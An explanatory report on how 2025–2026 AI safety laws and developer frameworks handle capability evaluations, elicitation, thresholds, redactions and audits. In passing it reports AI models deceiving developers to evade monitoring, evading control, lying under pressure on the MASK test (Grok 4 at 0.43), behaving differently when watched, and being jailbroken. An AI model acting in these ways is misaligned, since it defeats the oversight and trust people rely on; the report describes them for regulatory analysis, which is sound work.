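# How AI developers' compliance documents of 2025–2026 described capability tests, elicitation and thresholds

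## The documents, the laws and the vocabulary

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish accounts of what they find. For some years this was voluntary. Legal duties covering this practice took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The accounts are spread across several documents with different readers, and they use a few technical terms that a newcomer can easily misread.

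### Framework, system card and Model Report

A framework is a developer's standing document on severe risk. It covers all of the company's most advanced models and sets out which dangers the company tests for and at what point it would add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to post their frameworks on their websites, review them at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, unredacted access within five business days of confirming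 the framework.

A company can have two frameworks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says is meant to satisfy the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from what regulators ask for. A complaint that Anthropic broke "its framework" therefore needs to specify which one.

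A system card covers a single model and contains its test results. The developer writes it and publishes it when the model is released. Some developers title theirs "model card" or "safety report", and California's statute uses the term "transparency report" for the document it requires at each release.

The EU's Model Report also covers a single model, but the developer writes it for a regulator. Signatories send it to the AI Office before they place the model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, it covers the identification, analysis and mitigation of systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described Model Reports as "basically system cards". The contents may be similar, but the difference is large for anyone outside the AI Office because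 the AI Act's confidentiality article applies to what companies submit.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### From voluntary policies to legal duties

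The framework was the first of these documents to appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and dates the first company policy to September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more joined later, and by March 2025 twelve had published. METR found that nine of the twelve defined capability levels that would call for new protections, but only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full ability when testing it.

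California's first attempt at a law failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill called SB 1047 in September 2024 and then convened a working group of experts, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. The legislature came back a year later with something narrower. After that the dates come quickly:

- **European Union.** The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. Enforcement lagged by a year: the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the day from which the Commission could demand information or order a recall. For models that were already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.
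- **California.** Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
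- **Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, to give the bill its title as law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework duty and its yearly outside audits wait until 1 January 2028.

The AI Act binds every company that places a sufficiently advanced model on the EU market, but the EU's code of practice is voluntary. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the Act, though according to the code's own text it is not conclusive evidence. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which creates Model Reports. Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the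 Act, but they can do so by other means and have not committed to writing a Model Report in the code's form.

An amendment brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. The original text identified large developers by how much computing they used. The amendment replaced that with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Cooley judges that the result closely tracks SB 53, with additions on incident response, ownership disclosure and oversight. The heaviest duties, including publishing a framework and following it, fall on large developers in New York as well, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

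Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the yearly independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two states. California had considered and dropped this requirement. The Illinois act delays the framework requirement until 2028 but gives no later date for the transparency report, so that duty appears to begin when the act takes effect in January 2027. For a year, a large developer would owe Illinois a summary of assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. This probably matters little, since the act copies California's definition of a large developer and California already requires the framework.

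### Whom SB 53 covers, and what it counts as catastrophic

SB 53 is the state law that already applies, and the other two borrow from it, so its definitions are worth knowing exactly.

A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. For example, a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning (further training by reward) is covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

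All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework and a summary of the model's catastrophic risk assessment. A start-up with an enormous computing budget but little income could therefore release a frontier model without publishing any test results.

Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) noted that outside analysts put only a few models above SB 53's compute threshold at the time. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it, even though US government testers had found them much easier to hijack than American ones. More efficient training could put other capable models below the threshold too. Outsiders also can't easily check which models exceed it,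 because SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, considering, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

The definition of catastrophic risk has two halves, and a risk has to meet both. One half is size: the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other half is how the harm comes about. The model must do one of the following:

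- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Secondary accounts sometimes misstate the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* presents the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four separate routes to catastrophic risk, and gives the figure as "50 or more". Under the statute's wording, a model that evades control and harms nobody is outside the definition. Thousands of small frauds that add up to a billion dollars also seem to be outside it, because they are not a single incident. The law also excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, unless the other source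 is itself an AI model of this general kind, such as a competitor's chatbot.

SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own testing methods and thresholds, then holds them to those choices, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they depart from their own frameworks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The title of Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this arrangement: the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. How well this works depends heavily on what companies write down, because a vague framework is easy to comply with.

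### Five terms and a bottle of tablets

The documents share a technical vocabulary, and most of it has a household equivalent. Suppose the parents of a three-year-old have a bottle of tablets with a child-resistant cap and want to know whether the cap is enough or whether they need a lock on the cabinet.

They could fill an identical bottle with sweets and ask the child to open it. That is a *capability evaluation*, a test of what someone can do when trying. For an AI model, the task might be to answer questions about laboratory procedure or break into a practice network, and either the model or a person using it may attempt the task.

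Or they could leave the bottle on a low table, say nothing, and watch from the hallway. That is a *propensity assessment*, a test of what the child tends to do when she has a choice. Her propensity may not match her capability, since she may be able to open the bottle but have no interest in it, or she may try all afternoon and fail. Propensity assessments of AI models test for behaviors such as deceiving the user and working around a restriction. Samwald and colleagues treat a material change in either capabilities or propensities as a possible reason to reassess a framework. Propensity is harder to test than capability because a child who notices the parent in the hallway may behave differently.

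The parents should also decide in advance what would make them buy the lock, for example that their child can get at medicine without an adult's help. This is a *capability threshold*, the level of ability that calls for stronger protection or some other decision. It describes a real-world situation, which no single test measures directly.

So they need an *indicator*, something they can measure, such as whether she opens the practice bottle within five minutes. In AI, the indicator is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. An indicator can mislead. The child may fail to open the bottle, then climb on a chair and find the tablets that come in foil. A developer who reports a score well below some cut-off still needs to argue that the indicator tracks the threshold.

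The last term is *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the full ability. The parents can show her how the cap works, let her have ten tries, give her a rubber grip, and run the test after her nap. If they give a tired child one attempt at a bottle she has no reason to open, she will probably fail, and they will learn very little. The equivalents for a model are better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing time and extra training on the task. Weak elicitation generally makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. A well-brought-up child may also refuse to touch the bottle because she knows medicine is off limits, which shows that she follows the rule but not whether she could open the bottle.

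System cards contain most of the public evidence on individual models. SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a larger document, names system cards as an example, and treats publication there as compliance. Illinois copied the clause. Developers that already wrote system cards could therefore continue with them instead of starting a separate series of transparency reports. To interpret a test result in a system card, a reader needs to know what was tested, how many attempts the model had, and what result the developer had agreed would be a concern. A reader can also check whether the card and the developer's framework together show how the developer concluded that the model could be released.

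## How much detail each law asks for

What the law makes a developer write down partly determines whether readers can follow a release decision from its framework and system card. The laws differ on whether the developer must name its tests, describe its elicitation, state a threshold, identify its external evaluators, and give reasons for releasing the model. The three American laws require little on most of these. The EU's code of practice covers all five, but developers give the full details to the AI Office, not to the public.

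### The American texts

The core of California's SB 53 is section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code. Subdivision (a) lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers, so a company could add safeguards at one level and hold the model back at a higher one. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and how it uses third parties.

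A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. Read literally, that wording would allow a company to explain how its experts choose a threshold without publishing the threshold.

Subdivision (c)(2) covers the transparency report on each new model. A large frontier developer must include summaries of four things:

- (A) the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework;
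- (B) what those assessments found;
- (C) how far outside evaluators took part;
- (D) anything else it did to fulfil the framework for this model.

The list mentions neither elicitation nor thresholds. Thresholds were left out late in the process. According to a July 2025 analysis (California Assembly, 2025), committee amendments would have put capability thresholds into transparency reports as well as frameworks, and required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one. The enacted text mentions thresholds only in the framework clause, so a reader has to take the threshold from one document and the result from another, and the two may use different terms.

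New York and Illinois copied the four summaries almost word for word and kept them in the same order. They appear in section 1421(3)(b) of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) and in section 10(c)(2) of the Illinois General Assembly's act. One small difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. If companies write one framework for the whole country, which seems likely, New York's wording could become the working standard from January 2027. That wording applies only to the framework, so the summaries in the transparency report can stay as brief as California allows.

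Illinois's act uses the same verb as California's but also requires the four summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act does not define "machine-readable", and a machine-readable summary does not help much with verification if it contains no numbers.

### The EU code

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has separate rules for running tests and reporting them. Measure 3.2 commits signatories to evaluations that are at least state of the art, using methods suited to the model and the risk. The methods can include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find behavior that nobody thought to test for. The code does not prescribe a particular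 benchmark.

Appendix 3 sets the standard of quality, and its first part requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its score reflects the model's ability and not, for example, a broken tool or answers that leaked into the training data. It has external validity if the result holds outside the test. It is reproducible if another team could repeat it and get much the same result.

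Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring developers to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. Their effort must match what likely misusers could do and how they expect people to use the model. A test that relies on prompts alone is not enough if the scenario is a well-funded group that can fine-tune a model.

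The code also requires testing by independent external evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory can go without them only if the model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or if the signatory could not secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

Commitment 7 lists what goes into the Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model and how it is meant to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposes checks for this part. One is whether the report includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) for each of the company's AI systems that uses the model. Another is whether those prompts are consistent with the ones outsiders have extracted.

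Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it left. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision to proceed. These requirements are the largest gap between the code and the American laws. A company can comply with SB 53's transparency clause without explaining why it thought the model was safe enough to release.

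Under Measure 7.3, the developer must report all evaluation results that bear on the risks and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and, where there is one, the comparison with a human baseline. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a company from picking flattering examples. The samples let an official see why a model failed, for instance because it declined to answer.

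Outsiders will see much less of this detail. Signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The public version could be no more detailed than a Californian transparency report.

| Must the developer... | California SB 53 | What New York and Illinois change | EU code of practice |
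|---|---|---|---|
| name its tests? | Not expressly. It must summarise assessments and results: (c)(2)(A)–(B) | Illinois: summaries must be machine-readable | Yes, with tasks and scoring: Measure 7.3 |
| describe elicitation? | No | Nothing | Yes: Measure 7.3, with the standard in Appendix 3.2 |
| state a threshold? | The framework must describe the approach to thresholds: (a)(2). The transparency report need not mention them | New York: the framework must do so "in detail" | Yes, in the framework: measurable risk tiers, or other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk (Measure 4.1) |
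| identify external evaluators? | No, only the extent of their involvement: (c)(2)(C) | Illinois: a separate compliance audit from 2028 | Yes: their available reports, and why the developer chose them or had none (Measure 7.4) |
| give reasons for release? | No. The framework describes how reviews feed into such decisions: (a)(4) | New York: "in detail" | Yes: Measure 7.2 |

### The shortest summary that might pass

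Imagine a large developer that wants to write as little as possible about a new model called Orchard 3. Its whole entry on catastrophic risk could look like this:

> We assessed Orchard 3 under our framework for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It reached none of our thresholds. One outside organisation helped with the biological tests. Our safety committee reviewed the results before release.

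That is under forty words, and each sentence covers one of the four items in SB 53. A Model Report on the same tests would need much more detail. The details on the right are also invented.

| Entry under SB 53 | What the EU code would add |
|---|---|
| "We assessed Orchard 3..." (A) | The tests: 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and 40 practice break-ins. How markers scored them. That testers used a version without trained refusals and allowed ten attempts at each task |
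| "It reached none of our thresholds." (B) | The scores: 52 correct answers, against 61 for working virologists and 38 for the previous model. Five random transcripts from each test |
| "One outside organisation helped..." (C) | The organisation's report, if available, why the developer chose it, and what access it had. Why nobody from outside tested the cyber risks |
| "Our safety committee reviewed..." (D) | Why the remaining risk is acceptable and with what margin. What would overturn that judgement, such as new software that lets the model operate laboratory equipment |

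It is hard to predict whether a court would find that the short version satisfies California's act. The act does not define "summaries", and in ordinary English a summary can be as short as four sentences. But the act includes a legislative finding that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is needed. It also requires courts to read it liberally, in line with its purposes. The Attorney General could argue that one sentence covering four different dangers doesn't summarise any assessment.

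### Redactions and false statements

The three states have the same redaction rule. A developer may black out what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. An acceptable note might read, "We have removed the names of two pathogens for reasons of public safety."

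The redaction rule applies only to material that was in the original document. If the developer of Orchard 3 never mentions its laboratory test, it has redacted nothing and does not have to explain the omission. This gives a cautious company a reason to leave details out rather than include and redact them. SB 53 also does not say who may ask to see the unredacted text. In the EU, the AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted unless national security law prevents it.

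The ban on false or misleading statements partly makes up for summaries that give little detail. It covers statements about the risk itself, about how a developer manages it and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Suppose the testers of Orchard 3 gave the model one attempt per task, with its refusals switched on, and it declined to answer most of the questions. The statement "It reached none of our thresholds" might then be literally true but misleading. The developer would have a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief in a sloppy test would not be enough.

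SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. The Illinois act has the same limit. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, from an insurance and risk management publisher, suggests that New York's does too. A start-up with revenue below $500 million could therefore break the rule without facing a fine under these acts.

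The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Late amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and Morrison Foerster reports that New York's amendment cut its maximum for repeat violations from $30 million. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request.

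### The yearly audit in Illinois

Only Illinois requires developers to have an outsider check their paperwork, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company must hire an independent third party for this every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

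The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which sets duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, truthful statements and redactions. Section 10 obliges a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. If the framework commits it to ten attempts per task, the auditor can check whether it made ten. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether ten was enough, whether the threshold was sensible or whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

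Auditors get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The company pays the auditors, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess internal controls, and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted copy. The act lets the company keep its redactions even if they ask for the report. Yet a later section exempts unredacted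 audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters must have expected the state to obtain some.

There may not be enough people who can do this work. The auditors must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, which is a young profession. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the job and its pitfalls while California and dozens of countries sought mandatory audits.

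### Whether the law should be more specific

The main argument for leaving the detail to developers is that the science moves too fast. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, recommends starting with mandated transparency because prescriptive rules cannot keep pace with the technology. If California had written a particular benchmark into SB 53 in September 2025, developers would have to keep running it even after every new model scored close to 100 percent, and some would do little other testing.

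Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the problem as an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. On this account, SB 53 is a way to gather evidence first, from the companies that hold much of the expertise.

There are two further arguments for keeping some details secret. A full account of a biological test could show which steps of a dangerous procedure the model gets right, which would help someone choosing a model to carry out that procedure. An account of elicitation can also reveal commercially valuable knowledge, because the methods that get the best test performance from a model are often the ones that make it a good product.

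Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to letting developers set their own standards. ARI argues that companies' expertise should inform the rules, but that companies should not write the rules that bind them because they may benefit from weak oversight. The group adds that developers have gone backwards on safety over the past year. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also warns that enforcing compliance would have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General.

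SB 53 discourages detail because it holds companies only to what they wrote. A company that promises to give the model ten attempts at each task takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "use appropriate evaluations", because the first promise is easy to check and a breach of the second would be very hard to prove.

The fast pace of the science is a strong argument against laws that prescribe particular tests, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to describe the tests they chose, how many attempts the model had and what result would have been a concern. That information will still be useful when today's benchmarks are no longer used, and the EU code calls for it without naming any benchmark. Hazards and trade secrets are reasons to keep some details from the public, but not from a regulator with secure systems, and the states already allow redactions.

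The European arrangement also has drawbacks. The public has to trust officials to read the reports closely, and the AI Office needs staff who can. The demands may also suit only a few rich companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the chapter say they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They worry that the AI Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations will soon cover more companies than that.

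### Guidance and enforcement so far

Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among California's early implementation choices, which they expect to shape how the state manages these risks for years. Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential summaries and incident reports. SB 53 gives that office a limited power to recognise federal rules on incident reporting, but no express power to define "summaries". New York's act grants broader power, giving rulemaking authority to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office could perhaps define "in detail".

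The European Commission has had its enforcement powers over new models since 2 August 2026. The code's chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

Independent groups have produced templates for developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft framework for an imaginary company, with example language and blanks to fill in. It is based mainly on the EU code but has no official status, and METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the code.

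An early test of SB 53 concerned which incidents the law covers. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that it did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, called this a mistake. Under the statute, loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody will often fall outside both definitions.

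Some release decisions may also depend on reasons that companies do not have to record in any state document. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A company would not have to mention in any of SB 53's four summaries that it had waited for federal approval.

California may soon go further than Illinois. A bill called the Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

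## Finding the threshold: descriptions and numbers

To find out what result would have worried a developer, a reader usually has to look in its framework. The word "threshold" often refers to several things at once in these frameworks, and two companies that seem to make the same promise may differ on any of them.

### Harm, threshold, indicator and action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of concern, High and Critical. Its entry for High in biology and chemistry is good practice for finding the threshold. The harm OpenAI fears is a rise in terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents. The capability threshold is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating such agents, meaning help they could not have got from the tools of 2021. The action is to have strong security while developing the model, and safeguards against misuse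 before releasing it.

The entry describes the harm OpenAI fears and how it will respond, but gives no indicator that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the framework that its staff develop or adopt tests to show when a model may have reached a threshold, but the table of thresholds lists no test or score for this one.

A company can change one of these four things without changing the others. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It uses a much lower bar taken from California law: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The biological thresholds stayed the same. OpenAI calls them Tier 2 and Tier 3 there, but the definitions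 match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. Perhaps the same ability matters at both scales of harm, but neither document contains a calculation that would let a reader check.

The action a developer promises to take at a threshold can also change while the definition of the dangerous capability stays the same, so someone who compares only the definitions from year to year would miss it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a red line, and that some now cite competitors' actions as a condition.

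How sure a company must be before it acts also matters. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, calls for safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes acted when it could not rule out a crossing. It did so on 7 August 2026 for an upcoming model, Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If the two companies had identical thresholds and test results, OpenAI would probably act first.

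### The wording of each threshold

The table takes one threshold for biological or similar weapons from each of five developers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer and threshold | Key phrase | What a reader could measure | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (policy version 2.2) | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Whether science graduates do better on related tasks with the model than without it | How much better counts as "significantly" |
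| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | The same, with a comparison group limited to the tools of 2021 | How many novices must succeed |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Performance on parts of a scenario | The probabilities, and how much harm is "severe" |
| Meta, one of its threat scenarios | "can consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols" | How often people of a stated skill complete a chosen laboratory procedure | Which procedures, and how often is "consistently" |
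| Microsoft, High | "a meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor" making a known weapon | Whether graduates do better with the model | How much uplift is "meaningful" |

Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as a tiered system covering cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that METR quoted in December 2025 had a threshold above CBRN-3, called CBRN-4, for a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The policy has since moved to two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The new thresholds do not seem to be numerical either. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

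OpenAI is unusual in fixing its baseline to a year. It always compares its models with the tools of 2021, so the threshold does not rise as chatbots get better. But the definition does not specify how many people the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that it could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If one novice in 10,000 would succeed with the model's help, an uplift trial that gave the model to 100 people would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one success. The trial would almost certainly look reassuring, even though about a hundred in every million people with the right background could build a weapon with the model's help.

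OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has a similar gap. A model can reach it by finding and building working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, in "many" well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. "Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached this level, it described attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and readers had to rely on OpenAI's judgment that these were enough to meet the threshold.

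OpenAI applied the April 2025 wording to Astra, so the wording was still in use in the autumn of 2026. In August, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the Preparedness Framework to better reflect what future models can do.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. It has separate levels for misuse, for machine learning research and for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The CBRN definition includes the harm in the threshold. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack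 that would kill 20,000 people. The expected harm is 2 deaths a year. If a model raises the chance to 3 in 10,000, expected harm rises by 4 deaths a year, to 6.

This definition probably comes closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to check, because no laboratory test measures the probability of a terrorist attack. To check it, a reader would need Google DeepMind's scenarios, its estimates for each step and the amount of added harm it counts as severe. Google DeepMind (2025) last updated its framework in April 2026, when version 3.1 added another kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

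Meta starts by describing how a catastrophe could happen. In the text METR quotes, one biological outcome is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Meta lists specific scenarios under this outcome, including the one in the table. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, and Meta will stop development if it cannot mitigate this. The high and moderate levels depend on how much uplift the model gives towards a scenario.

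The scenarios are concrete enough that a biologist could design a trial around them, but the word "uniquely" is ambiguous. On one reading, a model that gives dangerous help stays below the critical level as long as a rival's model gives the same help, so Meta's threshold could rise every time a competitor releases a model. Meta has since published a fuller framework. The Future of Life Institute credits it with more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, but still asks the company to make its thresholds measurable.

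Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) differs in basing its levels on who gets the help. It tracks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone seeking a CBRN weapon. The levels METR quotes run from low to critical. Giving someone with a doctorate some help in making a known weapon is medium. Meaningful help for someone with a science education is high, and a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person is critical. A reader still can't put a number on any level, but can tell which of two results is worse.

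Microsoft's scale also shows that the same label can mean different things at different companies. OpenAI uses Critical for a model that could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or one that could run the whole process through laboratory equipment without a human. A model that made a known nerve agent much easier for an unskilled person to produce would therefore be critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI. Readers need the company's definition to interpret a headline that calls a model "critical" or "high risk".

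### The two numbers in xAI's framework

For about a year, one prominent framework was an exception because it used numbers as well as descriptions. The December 2025 framework from xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

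MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then put the model in a situation where lying would be useful, and compare the answers. A model that contradicted its own beliefs on 499 of the dataset's 1,000 questions would have met xAI's condition. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 0.43.

Both limits are easy to check, but neither is a capability threshold. The MASK limit applies to a propensity, how often the model lies when it has a reason to, and the limit on restricted queries applies to how often the model refuses. xAI also obtained its figures with safeguards switched on. Grok 4 scored 0.43 on MASK with a system prompt that told it to be honest, which xAI found lowered the rate of lying.

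The same model card shows that a model can refuse almost all harmful requests and still score well on tests of dangerous knowledge. Grok 4 answered a broad set of harmful requests at a rate of 0.00 to 0.01, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The framework names a different set, on biology and chemistry, but both measure how often the model answers harmful requests. xAI removed the safeguards for its tests of dangerous knowledge. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 scored 60 percent in the version for programmers and 71 percent in the consumer version, compared with 22.1 percent for human experts.

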